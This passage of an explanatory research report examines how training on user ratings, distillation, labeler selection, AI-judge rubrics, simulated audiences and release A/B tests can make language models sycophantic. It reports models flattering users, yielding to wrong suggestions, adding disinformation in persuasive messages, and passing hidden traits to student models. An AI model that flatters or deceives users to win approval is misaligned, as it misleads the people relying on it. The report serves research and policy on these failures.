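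The timing still matters for a ban on training on user ratings, because a "base model" may already have learned from finished assistants, some of which may have learned from such ratings. In their inventory of OLMo 3's mid-training data, Yang and colleagues list reasoning written by Google's Gemini and other existing models. They scored this material as no more than slightly sycophantic, so it may not have caused the jump.

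Pretraining may also give models a representation of sycophancy that later training can build on. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions associated with sycophancy from early versions of OLMo 3 and Apertus. Adding some of these directions to a finished model's activations made it more sycophantic, but directions from several early versions had no statistically significant effect.

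### Training on an older model's answers

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. Suppose a company trains a model on user ratings, and that model becomes sycophantic. The company then bans training on user ratings but uses the old model as a teacher to write example answers for a new one. If those answers flatter people, the student can learn to do the same.

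Removing the flattering examples may not be enough. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell the teacher in its system prompt that it loves a particular animal, such as wolves, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they fine-tune a copy of the same model, without the system prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and ask it to name its favorite animal.

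In one of Nief's tests, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to as much as 50%. But the share never exceeded 20% when the system prompt during testing differed from the one during training. The effect disappeared when the researchers updated all of the student's weights instead of training a small add-on called a LoRA adapter.

Cloud's team offered a mathematical explanation for why a shared base would matter, and a simplified version goes as follows. Suppose a small change d to the base model's weights produced the teacher. On a given text, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how small changes in the weights affect the output. If the student starts from the same base and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by a small multiple of JᵀJd. The overlap between that change and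 d is proportional to

d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on any text, even lists of numbers, therefore tends to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, and this can change its answers about animals too. A student with a different base has a different J, so the argument no longer applies.

Several experiments support this condition. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions became 16.8 percentage points more accurate at counting letters, but a student with a different base model didn't improve. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences didn't transfer between OLMo and Qwen, another open model family, in either direction.

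Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found that a shared base helps transfer but isn't necessary. They repeated the number experiment with many small models. When teacher and student shared a base, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their pretraining data, only 19% did, typically by 0.8 points. They also found transfer when they updated all of a student's weights, so LoRA isn't necessary either.

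The condition matters even less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from finished text. Tang and colleagues found that traits transferred this way in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Developers commonly use these probabilities to train smaller models. But most of these experiments involved harmless preferences in small models, and none tested whether a trait the teacher learned from user ratings passes to the student.

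Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy more directly in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions, objected to its correct answers and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. It switched 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training, although the preference data contained no clear examples of this behavior. In about half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on the same test.

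This kind of preference training makes a student more likely to produce whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. If one teacher writes all the preferred answers and another writes all the rejected ones, the student can learn the general difference between the teachers, even if no single answer shows it. Blank and colleagues tested this by training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models. The student's sycophancy rate was 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed. Across 15 students trained with different pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Larger teachers were often more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences between large and small models.

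Here the teachers and the student came from different model families, so the transfer didn't depend on a shared base model. Training the student to imitate only the preferred answers had less than half the effect. The increase also depends on the test, and the same stage of OLMo 3's training raised sycophancy by only 2 to 4 percentage points on Yang and colleagues' three measures.

Neither ban covers distillation, because the student model never learns from a user rating or a behavioral signal, and a teacher model that writes answers isn't a reward model. A stricter rule could also forbid training on the outputs of any model that had learned from user data, but developers would then need to know how every teacher was trained. OLMo 3's developers, for example, used answers from 23 different models for the other half of its main preference pairs.

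## Paid labelers, AI judges and simulated users who reward what users like

A developer that stops training on user ratings still needs a way to score answers during preference training. The usual substitutes are paid labelers and AI judges, which both the narrow and the wide ban allow. But if the developer asks them to choose the answers users would enjoy, the model can still learn users' tastes without training on any user's rating.

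### How labelers can stand in for users

The simplest method is to have labelers judge replies to their own messages, much as users do. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic did this for a public dataset called HH-RLHF. Paid workers talked with a model. At each turn they saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there.

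Labelers can also be told to judge by personal taste. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid labelers in five countries. They were told to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company might value. For its social chat models, Meta had labelers rank answers by how engaging they were.

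A developer can also pick labelers who resemble its users. Community Alignment tried to match its labelers to the people who use generative AI in each country by age, gender, education and ethnicity, to represent more points of view. A company could use the same method to recruit a panel with its customers' tastes.

A stricter version would test labelers against users' ratings. Suppose users pick the more flattering of two answers 70% of the time. Half of a company's labelers also pick it 70% of the time and the other half 30%, so the group is neutral on average. If the choices are otherwise random, a labeler who likes flattery agrees with users on 58% of questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), and one who dislikes it agrees on 42%. Over 200 test questions, the first would match users about 116 times and the second about 84, which is enough of a difference to tell which group nearly every labeler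 belongs to. If the company keeps the half that matches users best, the remaining labelers will pick the more flattering answer almost 70% of the time.

In this example, ratings determine whose judgments train the model, but no rating enters the training data. A company could argue that even the wide ban allows this, since a panel of people isn't a reward model. Neither of the two projects above used ratings this way. Anthropic evaluated its workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and Community Alignment's organizers checked labelers with attention tests and audits of their written explanations.

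### Early evidence from Anthropic's labelers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2024) provided the first large body of evidence that labelers' choices favor sycophancy. The researchers first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback, and found sycophancy in every one. For example, when a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

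To see whether human feedback could be responsible, they had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a formula to the labelers' choices:

probability of preferring answer A = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is 1 if A has more of a feature than B, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight that labelers seem to give that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices outside its training data, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

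No single feature moved the probability that labelers preferred an answer from 50% to more than about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but labelers also favored truthful answers. The data therefore favored both sycophancy and honesty, and the net effect depended on which answers were available.

Sharma and colleagues saw the same mixture in the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. That reward model had learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to shift toward the user's guess or repeat the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated such mistakes more often and increasingly tailored its feedback on a text to whether the user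 liked it. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

They also tested the reward model on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was hard.

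These crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so their errors probably came more from failing to recognize the true answer than from enjoying agreement. A company that replaces users with paid labelers may still get sycophantic training data, even if the labelers have no wish to be flattered, because they can't tell when a confident answer is false.

### What people preferred in three datasets

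Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. The formula fitted to HH-RLHF partly accounted for this by including truthfulness as a separate feature, but it didn't show whether labelers favored agreement when the user was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined that question in HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and the Chatbot Arena votes.

They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. An AI grader judged whether each claim was valid, then rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The gap in the table below is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

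| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for unsound moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers chatting with a model | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Paid labelers in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The gap in Community Alignment is small partly because 70% of its comparisons were between equally agreeable answers. Excluding such ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. So Community Alignment's labelers did have a weaker preference for agreement, at least among the answers they saw.

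The results weaken the claim that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user had made a valid factual claim than an unsound moral one. Inappropriate agreement appeared only in the preferred answer slightly more often than it appeared only in the rejected one. The difference was 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. People also tended to reject answers that wrongly contradicted them. In Chatbot Arena, unwarranted pushback appeared only in the preferred answer 2.2% of the time and only in the rejected answer 6.3% of the time.

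A small preference can still matter, because training can exploit it repeatedly. A model trained mostly on users who are right might also learn to agree in general, including with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels but didn't train a model on them, so they couldn't test either possibility. Two other AI graders also found a positive overall gap in every dataset, but the graders often disagreed about individual answers, so the direction of the results is more certain than their size.

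### Does the labeler's role explain the difference?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggested that people judge differently depending on the role they are given. A Chatbot Arena visitor may pick the answer they like, whereas a Community Alignment labeler may think more about values. There is some support for this idea in how preferences changed with the stakes of the conversation. As the stakes rose from low to high, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Perhaps people with a real problem want support, while paid workers become more careful when a mistake would seem serious.

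Community Alignment's instructions complicate this explanation because they told labelers to follow their personal preferences, as Arena voters presumably do. If the role matters, it may be because of who made the claim. The organizers supplied many of the opening prompts, so labelers often judged a first answer to something they hadn't said themselves, though they wrote their own messages after that.

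Community Alignment's answers came from a single model, which wrote most of them in sets meant to represent diverse values, while Arena votes usually compare different models. Community Alignment's organizers also kept politics, health and misinformation out of the prompts they supplied. Labelers had to explain 28% of their choices in writing, which might have made them less likely to choose an answer just because it was flattering. The organizers removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks.

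Community Alignment's labelers did not all dislike inappropriate agreement either. Among the Americans, the gap was +10.1 points for false factual claims but −14.2 points for disputed claims that users made about themselves. Each figure is based on fewer than 400 comparisons, but they suggest that the overall gap is small because opposing preferences partly cancel out.

### What Anthropic found in Claude conversations

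A reward model trained on several kinds of judgments may not score responses the way the product's users would. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied both users' ratings and a reward model. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, might lead users to false beliefs, make value judgments for them, or take over personal decisions. In some, Claude wrote complete romantic messages that users apparently sent word for word.

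Severe cases were rare among the 1.5 million conversations. The most common severe form, distortion of a user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. In more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three forms.

Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's words or value judgments, often because the user expressed regret. But ratings were above average when a user had adopted a false belief and acted on it. A user who doesn't realize that an answer was misleading has no reason to click thumbs-down, so even a developer who reads ratings only to find faults may miss such answers.

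To test a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers, the researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more samples did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers.

On these prompts, the reward model lacked the strong preference that users' ratings seemed to suggest, but it didn't correct the problem. The comparison is loose, because the ratings came from different real conversations while the reward model compared answers to the same artificial prompt. The AI grader that identified disempowering answers was also inconsistent. If the result holds more widely, replacing thumbs-ups with such a reward model would remove one source of pressure but wouldn't correct existing bad behavior.

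### AI judges with written rubrics

An AI judge usually follows a rubric, a short description of what makes an answer good. If the rubric defines a good answer as one that pleases the user, the judge will favor pleasing answers even if the developer never collects user ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this can happen by accident when a rubric names something that sounds harmless.

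The researchers started with 3,602 values that AI assistants express in real conversations, and used an AI model to find those most likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. They chose 20, including empathy, supportiveness, courtesy and mentorship. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each, from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy almost openly. The social harmony rubric favored answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong, and the customer focus rubric made the user's satisfaction the main measure of quality.

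For each value, the researchers also used an opposing rubric, which told the judge to favor things like accuracy, criticism or willingness to disagree. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with each rubric. The model wrote eight answers to a prompt, the judge scored each from 1 to 5, and the training algorithm calculated

advantage = (answer's score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight scores.

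It then made answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Even a small preference could therefore affect training if the judge showed it consistently.

After 1,000 steps, models trained with the original rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test messages, and those trained with the opposing rubrics on 36.9%, a difference of 2.95 percentage points before rounding. The rate was higher with the original rubrics for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately on 37.9% of messages. Compared with that, the original rubrics raised the rate by about 2 points and the opposing ones lowered it by about 1.

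This effect is modest, well below the 7-point rise the researchers found when they gave finished assistants a profile of the user. But it was still growing when training stopped. The difference between the two sets of rubrics was 0.3 points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. Longer training might have widened it further, but the researchers didn't test this.

They had also deliberately picked values likely to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 random values, emphasizing some, such as self-expression, raised inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing others, such as intellectual objectivity and realistic expectations, lowered it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-meant rubric can make a model more sycophantic, but not that AI judges usually have this effect.

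### Simulated customers, voters and readers

Developers can also replace users with a simulated audience. Williams and colleagues did this to study training on user feedback, but a company could do it to learn what sells. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts based on real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles.

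For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, giving each person's thoughts on the messages and picking that person's favorite. In one version of training, the model learned to reproduce the message that most of these simulated people preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In a second version, called text feedback, it also learned to predict each person's thoughts.

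El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new items and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content. The table below shows gains and harms from the same training run, which used text feedback, because the paper's abstract pairs some gains with harms from a different run. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Harmful content | Share before | Share after |
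|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

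Disinformation nearly tripled in Qwen's social media posts, the most striking increase. One post reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article said at least 78. In a sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. These problems appeared even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful.

Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate. Pleasing an audience doesn't always require deception. Whether it leads to deception depends on whether the audience likes the false details a model happens to add, and whether anyone checks them. The simulated readers chose between messages by appeal, so an invented detail counted against a post only if it made the post less attractive.

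The gains carried over to real people in the one case El and Zou tested. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost the same as its win rate with the simulated customers. A company may therefore be able to learn its customers' tastes fairly well without asking them. But the experiment covered persuasive writing, so it doesn't show how much a chat assistant would flatter its users after similar training.

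Neither ban clearly covers this kind of simulation. If a company trained the simulator on its users' choices, the simulator would effectively be a reward model, and the wide ban should apply. But El and Zou made their simulator by giving a set of biographies to an existing model from OpenAI, which trains partly on user feedback. Ratings that one company collects might therefore influence another company's model through the simulator, even if the second company has never collected any.

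### Which instructions reproduce user taste

User taste is most likely to enter training when a developer asks labelers which answer they would like best as users, rather than asking them to judge something else. The best evidence that wording matters comes from tests that changed only the instructions. Sharma, Tong and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The Claude 2 reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers from the same set.

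That reward model could evidently detect many sycophantic answers but didn't reject them by default. Asking for truth worked less well when the truth was hard to recognize. In another test, Sharma, Tong and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 answers to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice without the added exchange was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. Across all the misconceptions, the added exchange reduced sycophancy further but left it well above the ideal judge's level. Labelers also have trouble recognizing the truth in hard cases, so instructions to favor accuracy probably work best when labelers also have time, expertise and access to sources.

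A developer could also have labelers decide whether the user's claim is right before comparing the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader works in this order, so it can treat agreement as good when the user is right and bad when the user is wrong. A general instruction to prefer disagreement might teach a model to contradict people who are right.

Labelers should probably score tone and substance separately too. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took replies telling people that they had behaved badly in a personal conflict and rewrote them to acknowledge the person's point of view while keeping the verdict. In an experiment with 200 participants, the rewritten human replies scored 1.5 points higher than the originals on a seven-point quality scale. The rewritten AI replies, which had less room for improvement, scored only 0.13 points higher. Participants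 who agreed that the person was in the wrong also preferred the rewritten replies overall.

Labelers can therefore reward warmth without rewarding agreement, if the answers they compare offer both warmth and a clear verdict. But the participants weren't the people receiving the criticism, who might have preferred a different verdict. The warmer replies also scored as more sycophantic on several common measures, even though the verdict hadn't changed. A developer that trained against those measures could end up with a colder assistant that is no more honest. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) noted in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that none of the measures they reviewed tested how people perceive the answers.

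None of these studies gave human labelers different instructions for judging the same answers, which would be the most direct test. For now, the evidence for particular labeling instructions comes mostly from AI judges and from comparisons between datasets that differ in many ways. A company could obey either ban and still tell its labelers to choose whatever users would enjoy most. A rule meant to keep user taste out of training would therefore also have to cover labeling instructions, the selection of labelers and the rubrics given to AI judges.

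## Choosing which model to release by user tests and public votes

A developer usually ends up with several candidate models and has to choose one to release, no matter how it scored answers during training. In April 2025, OpenAI chose the version of a GPT-4o update that users had liked best in a test. That version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

### How a release test works

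A team first makes many versions of a model, each with a slightly different training recipe. OpenAI also tests small changes to the recipe separately and then combines them into one update, so it makes some choices before it has a finished candidate. If users' reactions guide these early choices, the choices can carry more information about users' taste than the final pick does. Twenty decisions to keep or drop a change carry up to 20 bits of information, compared with up to 3 bits for choosing among eight finished models.

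Next, the team runs automated tests of ability and safety and drops candidates that do badly. A trait can disqualify a candidate at this stage only if somebody tests for it. In spring 2025, OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of its release tests tracked sycophancy.

The team runs an A/B test on the remaining candidates. Software assigns users to versions at random, so any consistent difference between the groups should come from the models. The team compares the groups' ratings and use of the product, including how often users return. According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI uses such comparisons to calculate an internal score called the "win rate".

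Finally, managers decide which candidate to release, if any. Staff who have talked with the models may disagree with the user data, and somebody has to settle whether their judgment or the data counts for more.

### What a test with millions of users can detect

Suppose a share p of users return the next day, and the team gives each of two versions to n people. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the test will detect a real difference 80% of the time if the difference is at least about

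2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

If half of users return, the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect shrinks as follows.

| Users per version | Smallest difference in return rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points |
| 100,000 | 0.63 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 points |
| 4,000,000 | 0.10 points |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. A test on 1% of them, split evenly between two versions, would put 4 million people in each group. That is enough to detect the difference between return rates of 50.0% and 50.1%, which no employee could notice by talking with the models.

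Such small gains are worth having. In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily users by 5% before the end of the year. If every extra return counted as an extra daily user, 25 successive gains of 0.1 points would meet that goal. Because the tests are precise, luck also rarely decides the winner, so choosing the winner raises the return rate almost as much as it would if the tests had no error.

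The same test can miss serious harm to a small group. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 2,800 people in a group of 4 million. Suppose half of these people normally returned each day, but all of them did with a flattering version. The overall return rate would rise by only 0.035 percentage points, too little to detect reliably, and any detected rise would count in that version's favor.

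### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI published its own account of the update a week after releasing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave more detail about the choice in November in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

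OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of its products in early 2023. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that the tracking was controversial because researchers didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the share of people who came back each day or week had become an important measure of success.

Engineers made many versions of the update, using recipes meant to improve science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and gave those to some users in an A/B test. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

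HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH had felt off because it tried too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday, April 24 and finishing the next day. Users complained almost at once. One person mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH. It made an emergency change to the system prompt that night and began restoring an older version on Monday, which took about a day.

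Users in the A/B test had liked HH, but the public reaction was hostile. An A/B test averages over all users, so many mildly pleased people can outweigh a smaller number who are annoyed enough to complain. After the release, the annoyed users could also post their conversations, and others could see how absurd the flattery looked when it was directed at someone else.

OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GG was sycophantic too. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in math, science and coding. The complaints therefore led OpenAI to remove the most extreme version but leave a milder one as the default for hundreds of millions of people. If each update makes a model only slightly more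 flattering, users may never object strongly enough to get any of them reversed.

### Where OpenAI and its employees disagree

OpenAI and the employees agree on the central point. OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because of positive signals from the users who tried it, despite expert testers' doubts, and called this the wrong decision. It described the user data more vaguely than the employees did. It said that testers seemed to like the model and that it looks at usage patterns in its A/B tests, but it didn't mention rival candidates or users returning daily at a higher rate.

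The two accounts differ more on what staff had noticed. According to OpenAI, hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, though some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. But a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy before the release suggests that at least one team had identified the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. In that case, the warning carried little weight in the decision compared with the quantitative results.

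The accounts of the rollback also differ. OpenAI told users that they were getting an earlier version with more balanced behavior. That version, GG, may well have been more balanced than HH, but OpenAI left out of this description that GG had a similar fault.

OpenAI and the Times also explain the cause differently. OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward signal from thumbs clicks. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. The Times said training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. If the Times is right, a ban on training with ratings looks more effective, because it would have removed the main cause rather than one of several.

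### What a ban would have changed

Either ban would have removed the thumbs-based reward, so OpenAI couldn't have built HH as it was. The company could still have made many candidates without ratings, tested them on users and released the one that brought people back most often. Model Behavior would still have been arguing against test results that showed users coming back more often. It is unclear whether the released model would have been sycophantic, because OpenAI hasn't published how much the other candidates flattered users or whether users came back more often to those that did.

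GG was sycophantic even though the thumbs-based reward that OpenAI blamed was new in HH. But Schechner and colleagues reported that engineers kept training updates to GPT-4o on users' side-by-side choices, which both bans are meant to restrict. GG's faults could therefore have come from training, from an earlier release test or from both.

The case shows that a release test can push a company toward a sycophantic model over its own experts' objections, but not how often companies would select such a model from candidates that were never trained on user ratings.

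A release by xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has the same limitation. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the company gave preliminary versions of the model to a growing share of its users from November 1 to 14 without announcing it. In blind comparisons, people preferred Grok 4.1 to the previous model 64.78% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports sycophancy rates on a test in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. The rate was 7% for the older Grok 4, 19% for the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering, and 23% for the version that answers directly.

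So users preferred a model that gave in to wrong suggestions about three times as often, even though xAI had trained it to be less sycophantic. But xAI had also trained it on human feedback and on scores from AI judges, with style and personality among the goals. People may have liked its writing without ever seeing it give in to a wrong suggestion. These results don't separate the effect of the user test from the effect of training.

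### An experiment that could separate selection from training

A clean experiment would need candidate models that had learned nothing from user data. Researchers could train 50, run the usual A/B test on all of them, and measure each one's sycophancy with a separate test that nobody had used for training or filtering. The correlation between user score and sycophancy would give the expected effect of releasing the model users scored highest.

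The usual handful of candidate models would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If eight candidates showed a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9. With 50 candidates, the range would narrow to about 0.3 to 0.7. Giving each of the 50 to 100,000 people would take 5 million users, less than 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025.

Adding a second set of 50 candidates, trained with ratings but otherwise identical, would let researchers compare the two causes. The difference in average sycophancy between the sets would show the effect of training on ratings. Within each set, the gap in sycophancy between the users' favorite and the average candidate would show the effect of selection, but the correlation would be a better measure because a single favorite could be unusual by chance.

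Researchers could study repeated releases by building each new set of models from the previous favorite and running a parallel series that builds each set from a randomly chosen model. To test only the effect of selection, they would have to tell the people building the models only which model had won.

OpenAI and its competitors could run a sycophancy test on candidates from past updates and compare the results with A/B data they may already have. This would show whether the candidates users preferred tended to be more sycophantic than the ones they beat. Those candidates were often trained on user data, so the comparison wouldn't show what happens when such training is banned.

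### Chatbot Arena as a public release test

Companies also choose models with the help of strangers on Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors don't learn which two models they are comparing until they have voted. The site converts the votes into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of individual games. On Arena's scale,

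probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points only about 51%.

Many of the models on Arena are unreleased and appear under code names. Arena also sells evaluations to model developers. According to its *FAQ*, companies test many variations before a release, and votes can "directly influence which models move forward". A company can therefore use Arena's public leaderboard, as it would a private A/B test, to help choose which model to release. However, Arena's visitors come partly to compare models, and their votes don't measure whether they would return the next day.

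OpenAI used the site this way with GPT-4o. According to Schechner and colleagues, the company discovered how much people liked the model when it tested an anonymous early version there. After its release in May 2024, GPT-4o topped the leaderboard with record scores. When Altman asked staff in December 2025 to make better use of user signals, he gave the example that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena".

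Bhattacharjee and colleagues' analysis suggests that such votes somewhat favor agreeable answers. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues studied the effect of tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using an AI model to label the tone of answers on the site. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a model to insult them.

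These figures don't prove that cheerfulness wins votes, because better models may also be more cheerful. Length seems to matter more than tone. In the formula that Chen and colleagues fitted to the votes, the coefficient for answer length was about eight times as large as the one for a very positive tone. A cheerful answer also isn't necessarily sycophantic. But a developer that picks the variant with the most votes should expect some shift toward longer, more upbeat answers, whether or not they are more accurate.

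### Private tests before the release of Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of selection on the site. The researchers combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some companies tested many private variants at once and could keep the scores of the weaker ones secret. Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google tested 10. The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

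Private testing could also explain why the top-ranked model sometimes changed so quickly. A Google model took first place on November 14, 2024, an OpenAI model on November 20, and another Google model a day later. Singh and colleagues thought this unlikely unless Google had been testing several variants in parallel. They also wrote that companies commonly reach the end of development with several variants that are similar in overall quality but do best on different tasks. A company may then choose the variant with a clear lead on a public leaderboard as its official model.

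Their main complaint was that the highest of many scores tends to overstate a model's quality, because a high score is partly luck. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Scores also rose with the number of variants in simulations, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

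In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators disputed the size of the simulated gain, which they said depended on how much the researchers had assumed variants would differ. By the operators' own estimate, luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and the advantage fades as new votes come in. The scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. The operators added that any developer could test several variants, under a policy public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model "is a good thing".

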